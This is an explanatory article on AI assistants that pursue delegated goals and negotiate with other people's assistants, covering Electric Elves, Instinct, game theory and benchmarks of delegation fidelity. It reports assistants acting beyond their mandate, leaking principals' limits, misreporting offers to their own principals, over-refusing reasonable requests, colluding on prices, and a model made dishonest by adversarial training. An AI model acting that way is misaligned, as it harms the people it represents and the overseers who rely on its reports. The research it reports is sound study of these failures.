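# AI assistants with delegated goals: what happens when they deal with one another

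## What delegated-goal assistants are and how they came to deal with one another

An AI assistant with a delegated goal is a program that acts on behalf of one person or organisation, often without asking for approval of each step. The user names an outcome, and the assistant decides how to reach it, including which websites to open, whom to write to and when to pay. Such products reached the general public in 2025 and 2026, and some now contact other people's assistants. Researchers in game theory, economics and computer security study what happens when many assistants serving different users interact.

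Suppose Ruth wants to have dinner with three friends, Omar, Lena and Tom, one evening this week, and all four have AI assistants. She asks hers to find a night and a place for the four of them that isn't too expensive. Ruth is the *principal*, the person whose goal the assistant pursues, and arranging the dinner is the *delegated goal*. She hasn't named a restaurant or explained what counts as expensive, so her assistant has to decide both within its *mandate*, the limits on what it may spend, disclose or agree to. For example, it may be allowed to read her calendar but not to tell Tom why she is busy on Wednesday.

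Ruth's assistant then writes to the three other assistants, its *counterparties*. Each of them has instructions that Ruth never sees. Omar is vegetarian and would rather not cross town. Lena works until eight. Tom likes to spend more than Ruth does, which his assistant has learned from his old bills. The assistants compare free evenings, drop two restaurants and agree on Thursday at half past eight. Ruth's assistant books the table.

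On Thursday morning, an email moves Lena's last meeting to a later hour. Her assistant reads it and proposes nine o'clock to the others. This behaviour is *proactive*, meaning that the assistant acts because something around it has changed, without a new command from its principal. Among connected assistants, one such act tends to cause more. Ruth's assistant rings the restaurant and Tom's reschedules a taxi, without any of the four people touching a phone.

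### From software agents to "Siri talking to Siri"

Computer scientists first proposed software agents in the late 1980s, according to Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), and they had described most of the present idea by the mid-1990s. Pattie Maes, in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), described assistants that learned to sort mail and schedule meetings by watching their user, and that could ask other users' assistants for advice. A year later, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in *Intelligent Agents*, listed the properties that make a program an agent. These included taking the initiative and "social ability", meaning communication with other agents, so dealing with one another was part of the definition almost from the start.

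Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, defined an agent more simply, as "someone who acts on your behalf". They compared the agents of their day to a backseat driver who offers suggestions, a taxi driver who takes you where you ask, and a concierge who spares you the journey. Their own Internet Softbot was an attempt at the concierge. The user stated a goal, and the program worked out how to achieve it. For example, a user could ask for all of a colleague's technical reports that were not already stored locally. The Softbot would find the colleague's computer, look up which reports it held, and check which of them the user already had before planning the file transfers. Etzioni and Weld added that delegation is useful only if stating the goal is easier than doing the job, a condition that still applies. They acknowledged that the prototype rarely ran for more than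 a few days without a reboot, and they described its ability to communicate with other agents as rudimentary.

Agents reached ordinary households in the 2010s with Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which mostly carried out one spoken command and waited for the next. Najib (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, a lecture course adapted from slides by Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez, describes the next step as "Siri talking to Siri". Two Siris in conversation, unlike one alone, form a multi-agent system, in which the result of each program's action depends on what the other programs do. Automated traders in financial markets already formed such systems, and Najib cites the market crashes of 1987 and 2010 as evidence that their behaviour is unstable and hard to predict.

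Trading programs respond to prices, sometimes within milliseconds, while assistants exchange messages about restaurants and calendars, but both depend on what other agents do. Gutierrez and colleagues describe this dependence in general terms. Users delegate goals to their agents, but whether an agent can achieve its goal depends on how the others behave. To do well, it must therefore reason about their goals and allow for the fact that they are reasoning about its own.

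### OpenClaw, Instinct and their known contacts

By late 2026 this step has happened, at least between copies of one product. OpenClaw, an open-source program that anyone can install, helped make it possible. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. OpenClaw receives a message through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat service and passes it to a language model, which breaks the request into steps. OpenClaw then carries out the steps using the files, browser and command line of the user's own machine. It also stores what it has learned about the user. Because it runs continuously and keeps its memory between conversations, it can go on working towards a goal long after the message that set it. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and has more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure developers' interest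 better than use.

Instinct is meant for people who would never open a command line. It has its own telephone number, email address and cloud computer, and users text or ring it as they would a human assistant. In an interview, 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), the founder, Noah Shinn, gave the example of Instinct ringing a user, unprompted, to warn that a contract in the inbox needs a signature within five minutes, and offering to send a reminder email. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) describes more routine uses, such as summarising important email every morning, watching flight prices and chasing airlines for missing points. These products are sold on their ability to act without a command, but Instinct once sent a reply to a company's press officer while Bhatia was still working on the wording.

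Usage figures are patchy. Instinct passed 100,000 users within weeks of its launch, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026). The interview with Shinn puts its recent growth at 10 to 11 percent a day, which doubles the number of users in about a week and can't last long. Instinct was still invitation-only at the time. Investors had quadrupled the company's valuation in about four weeks, according to Constantin's *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (2026). Meta's competing assistant, Muse, probably reaches more people. It was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, according to Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), which also found that most people had no idea what to do with such a tool.

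*Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) describes a "trust network" through which one user's Instinct can make plans and exchange files with the Instincts of friends and coworkers. According to Shinn, two Instincts can settle the time of a meeting without further input from their principals, and a group of six friends lets its assistants plan an outing every weekend. Those assistants choose an event by comparing the friends' free hours, shared interests and recent listening on Spotify. On one occasion they ordered a single large car, worked out the order of the pick-ups and told each person when to come downstairs. The dinner with Ruth and her friends closely resembles these reported uses.

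*Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces two users' posts about more everyday dealings. One user had their Instinct ask their sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. Another told her Instinct to contact her boyfriend's to plan a surprise for him, and then posted the text his Instinct sent him.

These are contacts between friends and relatives, on one company's network, about small matters. A much larger group of agents post and comment on the social site Moltbook, but they deal with one another less than its size suggests. 張 (2026), in *AI代理2026社交網絡*, reported more than 180,000 posts and 460,000 comments there, with a reciprocity rate of only 3.8 percent, compared with 10 to 30 percent in human communities. Most of the agents broadcast, which does not work for an assistant that has to get a table, a price or a date from somebody else's assistant.

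### Different principals

Some AI agents that talk to one another all work for the same person. When a programmer gives a large task to a coding agent, for example, the agent may start several subagents, including one to write code and another to test it. Hylak reserves the term "agent to agent communication" for cases like your agent talking to your boss's agent, where the agents serve different people, though the software may be identical in both cases.

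Subagents share one principal and one task, so their joint work can be judged by how well it accomplishes that task, and the principal is entitled to judge it. They also have no reason to mislead each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents with the same preferences can solve many coordination problems by talking. One agent announces what it will do and the others plan around it, since none of them would gain by lying.

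With four principals this remedy weakens. If Ruth's assistant announces a cheap restaurant, Tom's has a reason to object, and perhaps to claim that Tom is free only on the night it is closed. Each assistant may also have information it should keep private. Above all, there is no agreed best dinner. We can say which plan Ruth prefers and which Tom prefers, but no single person can declare the outcome correct or order all four assistants to start again.

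The line is less sharp in practice than in principle. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on the same road. The cars have different principals, but a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either, so their interests nearly coincide. Friends planning a dinner also have closely aligned interests, while the interests of a buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant are much less aligned.

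### Strategy, payoff and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. A game has players, a set of *strategies* for each player (the courses of action open to it), and *payoffs*, numbers that measure how well each outcome serves each player. A small example can be built on a case that Hammond and colleagues mention in passing, in which an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, then let its user decide later and cancel the rest.

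Suppose two assistants, A and B, serve two strangers who both want to eat out on Friday. Each assistant can book one table or hold tables everywhere. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each pair.

| | B books one table | B holds tables everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| A books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A holds tables everywhere | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each assistant books one table, both principals eat well. If only A holds tables at every restaurant, A's principal can choose among them and B's gets whatever is left. If both do it, each holds half the tables in town, neither principal has much choice, and the restaurants are left with empty seats.

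If B books one table, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by holding many. If B holds many, A gets 1 by booking one table and 2 by holding many. Holding many is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both assistants hold many tables and get 2 each, although both principals would have preferred the outcome where each gets 3.

That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the notation that Najib uses, σᵢ is the strategy of player i and uᵢ its payoff. The strategies (σ₁, …, σₙ) form an equilibrium if there is no player i with an alternative σᵢ′ such that

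uᵢ(σ₁, …, σᵢ′, …, σₙ) > uᵢ(σ₁, …, σᵢ, …, σₙ).

The pair 3, 3 fails this test, because either assistant could move to 4. A promise between them would not fix this by itself, since each would still gain by breaking it. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a deposit on every reservation.

Other games have several equilibria. Everyone driving on the left is one and everyone driving on the right is another, and a newcomer can't tell from the payoffs which is in force. Some games have none if each player must settle on one definite choice. Najib describes a game in which one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. For example, a man might want to be at the same party as his former girlfriend, while she wants to be at a different one. Whatever their assistants arrange, one of them will have a reason to change it.

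An equilibrium predicts behaviour only as far as the players understand their situation and pursue their payoffs consistently, and an assistant built on a language model may not do so. Gutierrez and colleagues treat the Nash equilibrium as a natural starting point and note that stricter ideas of rational choice exist. One of them, the strong Nash equilibrium, also requires that no group of players could gain by changing their strategies together. No outcome of the restaurant game is a strong Nash equilibrium, because the two assistants could gain by leaving 2, 2 together, and either could gain by leaving 3, 3 alone.

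### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether we want the agents to cooperate and, if so, whether they have the same objective. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share an objective but still fail to achieve it. In the dinner example, this would happen if each of the four assistants acted as the organiser and booked a separate table.

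In a traffic version of the problem, researchers trained one language model on the American rule for making way for an emergency vehicle, pulling over to the right, and another on an Indian rule, pulling over to the left. The two models then had to clear a path together. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to have incompatible habits, the figures don't measure how often assistants will differ on their own. They do show that two models can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a good rule.

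*Conflict* here includes much more than fighting. It covers any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be made better for at least one of them and worse for none. The restaurants full of reserved but empty tables are one example. A larger one is a shared resource that everybody has a reason to overuse. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models that had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. Today's models are far more capable, but that does not necessarily help here, for a reason that becomes clear when this failure is compared with the remaining one.

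*Collusion* is cooperation where we want competition. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner tells an assistant to look after the profits. Each assistant finds that the other matches every price cut, so both stop cutting. Neither has proposed anything to the other, but the owners are content and drivers pay more. Hammond and colleagues list the German retail petrol market as one historical case of collusion. Unlike the other failures, collusion leaves the agents' principals satisfied, so asking them whether they are satisfied won't reveal it.

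The authors expect better models to make miscoordination rarer, because it comes from agents not communicating enough and not knowing what others will do. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' objectives and which more capable agents may make worse. For example, an assistant that is better at booking restaurant tables for its principal can also leave fewer tables for everyone else.

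Some of this is familiar from human society, where people with different interests have always got in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues expect assistants that serve their users faithfully to mirror the mixture of cooperation and competition among those users. They also allow that AI could reduce conflict, by searching through more possible compromises than people would have the patience for, or by monitoring agreements. But people often hold back because something takes too much effort, and assistants remove that obstacle for everybody at once. Anyone could always have telephoned every restaurant in town, for example, but hardly anyone did, because it would have taken the whole afternoon.

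Most work on AI safety aims to make a single system do what its principal wants, and developers mostly test their systems in isolation. Hammond and colleagues argue that even complete success at this would not prevent conflict between agents whose principals have diverging interests, and that errors which are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network of them. The two assistants in the restaurant game would pass any test of obedience, because each did what its principal would have wanted given what the other was doing. To find the fault, one has to examine the pair. This is quick with a handful of players and a table of payoffs, but for thousands of assistants whose payoffs nobody has written down, researchers need other methods, such as simulation and rational verification, the automated checking of what can happen in a system's equilibria.

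## How a person's goal becomes an assistant's instructions

The two assistants in the restaurant game had a payoff table that described exactly what their principals wanted, but Ruth's assistant had only one sentence about a dinner. Before booking, it has to find out what she prefers, turn that into instructions it can follow, and learn the limits of its mandate, deciding along the way what to ask her. Afterwards, it has to tell her what it did. Some of what Ruth wanted can get lost at each step. *Delegation fidelity* is how closely an assistant's actions match what its principal wanted and permitted.

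Economists study delegation using principal–agent theory. *Loyal Agents* (2026) summarises the theory as covering decisions made on someone's behalf when interests conflict and one side knows more than the other. For example, an estate agent on commission may prefer a quick sale to a high price. An AI assistant earns no commission, but training can give it habits that do similar harm to its principal, the person it acts for. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small language models to bargain, identifies several: disclosing information too early, accommodating the other side too much, and preferring an agreement even when it is bad for the principal.

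### Preferences, instructions and limits

Ruth asked for a restaurant that isn't too expensive, and her assistant has to infer what else she wants. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that such an assistant must distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints. Suppose Ruth took taxis for a month because she had sprained her ankle. An assistant that reads her receipts may conclude that she dislikes walking and rule out the best restaurant. Ruth would probably never notice, because she sees only the remaining options.

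*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes the handover as a search for *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that two parties need to share to understand each other. The assistant may misread a stated preference, so the user needs a way to check what it has understood. Ruth's assistant could reply "under £30 a head, within half an hour of your flat" before it contacts anyone, which would take her a few seconds to read. A questionnaire about cuisine, noise and lighting would be more thorough, but filling it in might take her as long as booking the table herself.

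The short reply also shows what an instruction leaves out. "Not too expensive" has become a £30 limit, which excludes an excellent place at £32, although Ruth would happily have paid the extra £2. A program can easily follow a number, but the number doesn't include the trade-off behind it. In principle she could supply a *utility function*, a score for every possible outcome that reflects how much more she would pay for better food or a shorter journey, but hardly anyone could write one down.

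According to Mirsky and colleagues, people describe the outcome they want much more explicitly than they specify who has the authority to decide how to reach it. A user may let an assistant gather information but expect to make the important decisions personally. Ruth might think she had asked for suggestions, then discover that her assistant had made a non-refundable booking.

Payment protocols make one part of the mandate explicit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records a user's authority in digital documents, also called mandates, which are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. If the user is present, the assistant fills a basket and the user signs a *cart mandate* for those items at that price. A user who will be away can sign an *intent mandate* beforehand, setting conditions, such as a maximum price, under which the assistant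 may buy. A separate *payment mandate* shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part.

In a dispute, the parties can compare the purchase with what the user signed. Ruth's signature can show that she approved a ceiling of £120, but not that £120 was the ceiling she intended. It also doesn't limit what her assistant says to a seller before the payment.

### When to ask: the Electric Elves

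No instructions cover every case, so an assistant must sometimes choose between asking its user and acting alone. Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this choice in 2000, when they began using Electric Elves, a system of personal assistants that rescheduled their meetings with one another. Each user's assistant, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, tracked the user's location, in some cases through a satellite receiver attached to a handheld computer. When a user was running late, Friday could postpone the meeting and notify the other Fridays, which told their users. It also ordered lunch and could volunteer its user to give a talk.

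*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the first version of Friday learned its rules. Friday recorded a dozen facts about each situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program then turned the answers into two *decision trees*, which are branching series of questions about the situation. One tree selected an action and the other determined whether to consult the user. But when a user didn't reply, Friday waited indefinitely while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. So the researchers gave users five minutes to answer before Friday acted alone.

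This made the system faster, but it also led to some mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

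The researchers replaced the learned rules with a method from decision theory, which compares the expected benefits and drawbacks of each possible action. Friday now planned a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps that could hand the decision to the user, take it back or allow more time for it. One such strategy is to ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and decide alone if there is still no answer.

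To value a strategy, the method needs the likely quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment and the cost of keeping people waiting. Let Q(t) be the expected quality of a decision made at time t, W(t) the cost of waiting until then, and P(t) the probability density of a reply from the user. If Friday asks, waits until time T and then decides alone, the expected utility is

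EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [Q_Friday(T) − W(T)].

The integral covers the cases in which the user answers in time, and the second term covers those in which the user doesn't. Postponing the meeting carries a fixed penalty, but it also reduces the penalty for waiting for an answer, because there is more time before anyone is left sitting in the meeting room.

Scerri and colleagues calculated the utility of different choices by the assistant Friday for two kinds of meeting. For a small meeting in which the user had an active role and was in the office, the utility was 14.8 if Friday decided alone at once, −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked first and then decided alone. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role and was away from the department, asking first was worth 14.6, the same as deciding alone. No fixed rule about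 when to ask could suit both meetings.

Friday chose its actions with a *Markov decision process*, a model in which a program computes the best action for every possible situation, allowing for chance. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, defined by factors such as the user's location and the time remaining. A wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. The researchers also set an infinite penalty for postponing the same meeting a fourth time.

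Users could add their own restrictions, an early form of mandate, without having to express their knowledge as probabilities and costs. Some forbade the assistant, Friday, to move meetings into their lunch hour. Others required it to ask them in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting.

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most of these users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without help. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier disasters happened again, though they were assessing their own system and its users were their colleagues. Some people adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. According to *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, the project began as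 a study of teamwork among programs, but privacy and office etiquette became research problems too.

The method worked partly because each Friday assistant tried to maximise the utility of the whole team, so it considered the inconvenience to other users before postponing a meeting. An assistant that serves one person among strangers has no reason to consider that inconvenience unless its principal cares about the strangers or somebody charges for the delay. Otherwise, postponing a meeting 50 times could be the right decision for it.

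Asking more often doesn't fully solve the problem, either. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that a person without enough context or time can't supervise much through approvals. A good report afterwards can help. Bansal and colleagues include whether the assistant achieved the goal and whether its actions had side effects. Suppose Ruth's assistant tells Tom why she is busy on Wednesday, then reports to her only "Thursday, half past eight, booked". She can't object to a disclosure she doesn't know about, and her assistant may well do the same next week.

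### Measuring delegation fidelity

An assistant can close a deal by giving away everything its principal wanted to keep, so checking whether it completed the task, though easy, is not enough. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) therefore tests assistants against duties that the law imposes on human agents, such as staying within their authority and keeping confidences. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 situations in which an assistant negotiates over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. In each situation, the assistant faces seven versions of the counterparty, which makes 1,764 scenarios in total. One version is cooperative, while others make very low offers, invent deadlines or hide instructions in their messages.

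Each mandate contains two thresholds. A person selling a bicycle, for example, might let the assistant accept any offer of $450 or more and forbid it to accept less than $400. The assistant must ask the principal about any offer in between. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens the lower limit during the negotiation. The principal is a simple program that always replies, so asking takes one turn and the assistant's questions never go unanswered, as they did with the early Fridays.

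The counterparty follows a script, which makes the results comparable between models. After each refusal it concedes a fixed share of the remaining gap, and it can concede more if the assistant presents useful evidence such as a receipt. If the assistant reveals the principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and doesn't move again. Liu first tested a carefully written program that didn't use a language model. It behaved faithfully and reached the right outcome in 92 percent of the test scenarios, securing on average 0.70 of the gain available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the gain fell to zero.

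The 17 language models in the study did worse. They achieved what Liu calls *faithful success*, the right outcome without a breach of the mandate or of confidentiality, in 6 to 75 percent of the 1,435 test scenarios. Of their agreements, 48 percent involved at least one breach. Most models were better at respecting the principal's limit than at keeping it secret. Individual models disclosed it in 2 to 80 percent of the negotiations.

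In one example, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her assistant asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if she got less than $145. She got $145. The assistant ran on the model with the best overall score.

Some assistants also gave their own principals false information by asking them to approve amounts the counterparty had not offered. One model did this in 27 percent of its negotiations, and no other model did so in more than 7 percent.

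These figures come from open-weight models of modest size, with extended reasoning off or set low, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The scripted counterparty is also harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. But a company that negotiates with thousands of assistants has an obvious reason to program its assistant to act like the scripted counterparty.

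Liu tried several remedies on one of the models. A software check on binding actions prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosures, because it didn't read the messages. Signed payment mandates have the same weakness. Loyalty instructions reduced the breaches but also cut the share of negotiations ending in agreement from 59 to 26 percent.

Those instructions came from PrincipalBench, a set of 75 tasks that Li and Shi built to test assistants under social pressure (*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, 2026). In one task, an assistant selling a used car must not reveal the owner's lowest price, give in to a false deadline, or remark that the owner seems "pretty motivated". An assistant could pass such tests by refusing everything, so Li and Shi also count how often it refuses the principal's reasonable requests.

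Of the 13 models tested, nine failed in less than 20 percent of cases and three failed in 54 to 75 percent. Almost all the failures of these three, which included GPT-5, were refusals, and the loyalty instructions made them refuse even more. The instructions describe the counterparty as a stranger to distrust, and an assistant can mistake its own principal for that stranger. This mistake occurred in nine of 12 trials designed to provoke it. Labelling each message to show whom the assistant was addressing reduced the number to three.

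Li and Shi could not produce a model that both rarely leaked and rarely refused, either with instructions or with further training. They think the trade-off is structural, though most of their training experiments used small models. They also cite Anthropic's experience with a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, where training to resist adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

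An assistant can keep every secret and still get a poor deal. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, measures how much of the available value an assistant obtains for the person it represents, from 0 (the other side's ideal outcome) to 1 (that person's ideal outcome). It also scores *due diligence*, or how often the assistant does what a competent representative would, such as checking the calendar or making a counteroffer. The second score separates skill from luck, since an assistant that accepts the first offer may happen to receive a good one.

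The four models tested almost always completed the task. On calendar tasks, each combined a good result with a sound process in more than half of the cases, but on purchases all four scored close to zero. GPT-4.1 made little effort to negotiate. The three newer models negotiated diligently but still ended up near the seller's ideal price in about 90 percent of cases. Instructions to defend the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 on purchases and 0.21 on calendar tasks.

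Microsoft Research acknowledges that the scores don't account for relationships. For a dinner among friends, Ruth may want her assistant to give way to Omar. A low score can indicate either weak bargaining or ordinary politeness, so the assistant has to know whether its principal wants it to bargain hard or give way.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives two reasons why a group of principals may do badly. Failures of control occur when an agent doesn't act on its own principal's preferences, and failures of cooperation occur when the agents don't work well together. Either can come from mismatched preferences or a lack of competence. The benchmarks mainly measure control, whereas the restaurant game was a failure of cooperation.

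### Giving an assistant a different goal

A principal can sometimes do better by giving an agent a goal that differs from the principal's own. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers analysed it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, examined what the owners of competing firms would tell their managers to maximise.

In their model, each owner cares only about profit but can reward the manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

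α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue.

If α is 1, the manager has the same goal as the owner. A lower α makes the manager care less about costs and produce more. The owners choose their values of α at the same time. The managers then learn both contracts and decide how much to produce.

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. If each manager maximises their own firm's profit, each firm produces 33⅓ units. The price is then 53⅓, which leaves a margin of 33⅓ per unit and a profit of about 1,111 for each firm.

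Now let A's owner change the goal. A manager with weight α on profit acts as if a unit cost 20α instead of 20, and the outputs of the two firms become

q_A = (120 − 40α_A + 20α_B) / 3 and q_B = (120 − 40α_B + 20α_A) / 3.

If B's manager still maximises profit, A's owner does best by setting α = −0.25. A's manager then behaves as if each unit brought in an extra 5 instead of costing 20, and produces 50. B's manager knows this and cuts output to 25, because producing more would lower the price enough to reduce B's profit. A earns 1,250 and B earns 625.

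B's owner has the same opportunity. When each owner chooses the best reply to the other, both set α to 0, so their managers pursue only revenue.

| Goals given to the managers | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 33⅓, 33⅓ | 53⅓ | 1,111 and 1,111 |
| Only A's goal is distorted | 50, 25 | 45 | 1,250 and 625 |
| Both goals are distorted | 40, 40 | 40 | 800 and 800 |

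Both owners would rather earn 1,111 than 800, but if only one of them went back to rewarding profit alone, that owner would earn about 711. The owners face the same problem as the two diners in the restaurant game, though their customers benefit from the lower price.

Instructions to bargain hard can have a similar effect. Suppose Ruth would accept £200 for her bicycle but tells her assistant to refuse anything under £260. A buyer who would pay up to £280, and who knows that the assistant will stick to its instruction, does best to pay £260. But the buyer can also give an assistant a fixed instruction, such as never to pay more than £220. If both do this, the sale fails, although any price between £200 and £280 would have suited them both. By analogy with the duopoly, we should expect each principal to be tempted to give tough instructions, and all of them to do worse when everyone does so.

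Whether toughness or restraint works better depends on whether the other side gives way or responds in kind. Fershtman and Judd find the opposite distortion when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. An owner then wants a less aggressive manager, because a high price encourages the rival to charge more as well.

The other side must also be able to observe the instruction. B's manager cut output only because A's contract was known. If A's owner had secretly told the manager to produce 50 units, B would have kept producing 33⅓, and A's profit would have fallen to about 833. Fershtman and Judd think it reasonable to assume that managers know each other's contracts, because contracts rarely change and rivals can learn about them over time. An assistant's instructions are usually private, and its principal can rewrite them in a minute, so the buyer can't tell whether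 Ruth's £260 is a real limit or a bluff. The limit might be more convincing if the product had a reputation for never yielding, or if the buyer could read a signed mandate that Ruth couldn't quietly replace. With such a mandate, she would want to publish the £260 and keep the £200 secret.

Finally, the instruction has to change what the assistant does. In Project Deal, a trial market in which Anthropic's model Claude traded on behalf of employees, instructions to negotiate aggressively made no clear difference to prices. If assistants get better at following such instructions and at proving that they have them, more principals will have a reason to instruct their assistants this way. Some researchers are therefore looking for *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to the instructions that are certain to leave no principal worse off.

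## How two assistants bargain

An instruction to bargain hard over the price of Ruth's bicycle has no effect until her assistant finds a buyer. The two sides then have to exchange offers, agree on a price, and hand over the money and the bicycle, and the sale can fail at any of these steps.

### Finding and addressing a counterparty

Two Instincts can contact each other because one company runs both. Assistants from different makers need a common format for messages. Google published one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025, and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Under A2A, a program that accepts messages from others publishes an *agent card*, a small file usually kept at a standard web address. The card lists what the program can do, where to send messages and how callers must identify themselves. A cycle shop's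 card might list quotes for used bicycles as one of its program's services.

Ruth's assistant reads the card and sends the shop a message. The shop's program can reply at once or open a *task*, a numbered record with a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". If the program needs the frame's size, it sets the status to "input required" and waits. The number lets both sides return to the same conversation days later. Neither side has to reveal its instructions, its memory or the model it runs on.

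A2A delivers the messages but leaves the bargaining to the two programs. The protocol doesn't define a fair offer, and a genuine card doesn't prove that the shop will honour its price.

### Reservation prices and the range of agreement

In December 2025, an Anthropic employee called Celine was selling a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed work on its tyres and latch. Her colleague Rowan wanted a bicycle of any kind. Their assistants met in the trial market that Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes. At Rowan's request, Rowan's assistant bargained in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Celine's assistant suggested $75, Rowan's offered $55, Celine's proposed $65, and Rowan's accepted.

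A *reservation price* is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. Rowan's assistant had announced that it could spend up to $100. Celine's minimum isn't public, so suppose it was $30. Any price between $30 and $100 then leaves both of them better off than no sale, and negotiators call this range the *zone of possible agreement*. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measure how well each side does by its share of the range. If the seller's limit is s, the buyer's limit is b and the price is p, then

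seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s) and buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s).

At $65, Celine and Rowan each gain $35, half of the available $70. In a parallel run of the same market, Celine's assistant used a weaker model and sold the same bicycle to Rowan for $38. With the same limits, her gain would fall to $8, or 11 percent of the $70.

Each side usually knows its own limit and has to guess the other's. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* describes a study in which both assistants had access to a product's retail price, but only the buyer's had access to the budget and only the seller's to the wholesale cost. Rowan's assistant gave away information by naming $100. A sharper seller could have used it, but Celine's assistant still opened at $75.

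Keeping limits private protects each side, but it also destroys some sales that would have benefited both. Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out a simple case in 1983. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Both have a reason to shade their figures. In the simplest Nash equilibrium, they write

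buyer's price = ⅔ b + 8⅓ and seller's price = ⅔ s + 25.

A buyer with a limit of $60 then writes $48.33, and a seller with a limit of $40 writes $51.67. They don't trade, although $50 would have suited both. A sale goes through only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. About 44 percent of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the loss is about 16 percent of the total possible benefit.

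Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale when the buyer's and seller's price limits are both private, participation is voluntary and no outsider subsidises the trade. Assistants can make haggling quicker, but speed and patience alone can't prevent the loss of some worthwhile sales.

### From talk to a binding deal

In ordinary conversation it is often unclear whether a price is an offer. If Rowan's assistant writes that it "could maybe stretch to $60", Celine's assistant might treat this as a commitment when Rowan's meant it only as a hint. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulated market by giving assistants separate commands for making an offer, answering an offer and sending a message. An assistant can write anything in a message, but only accepting a formal offer makes a deal. Other commands let it look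 up past prices, wait, or leave the negotiation.

The two sides then have to carry out the deal. In Project Deal, the assistants confirmed each agreement in writing, and the employees later met to swap the goods. Strangers would also need a way to pay, proof of delivery, and someone to complain to if the latch turned out worse than described. The signed mandates help with payment.

### Project Deal

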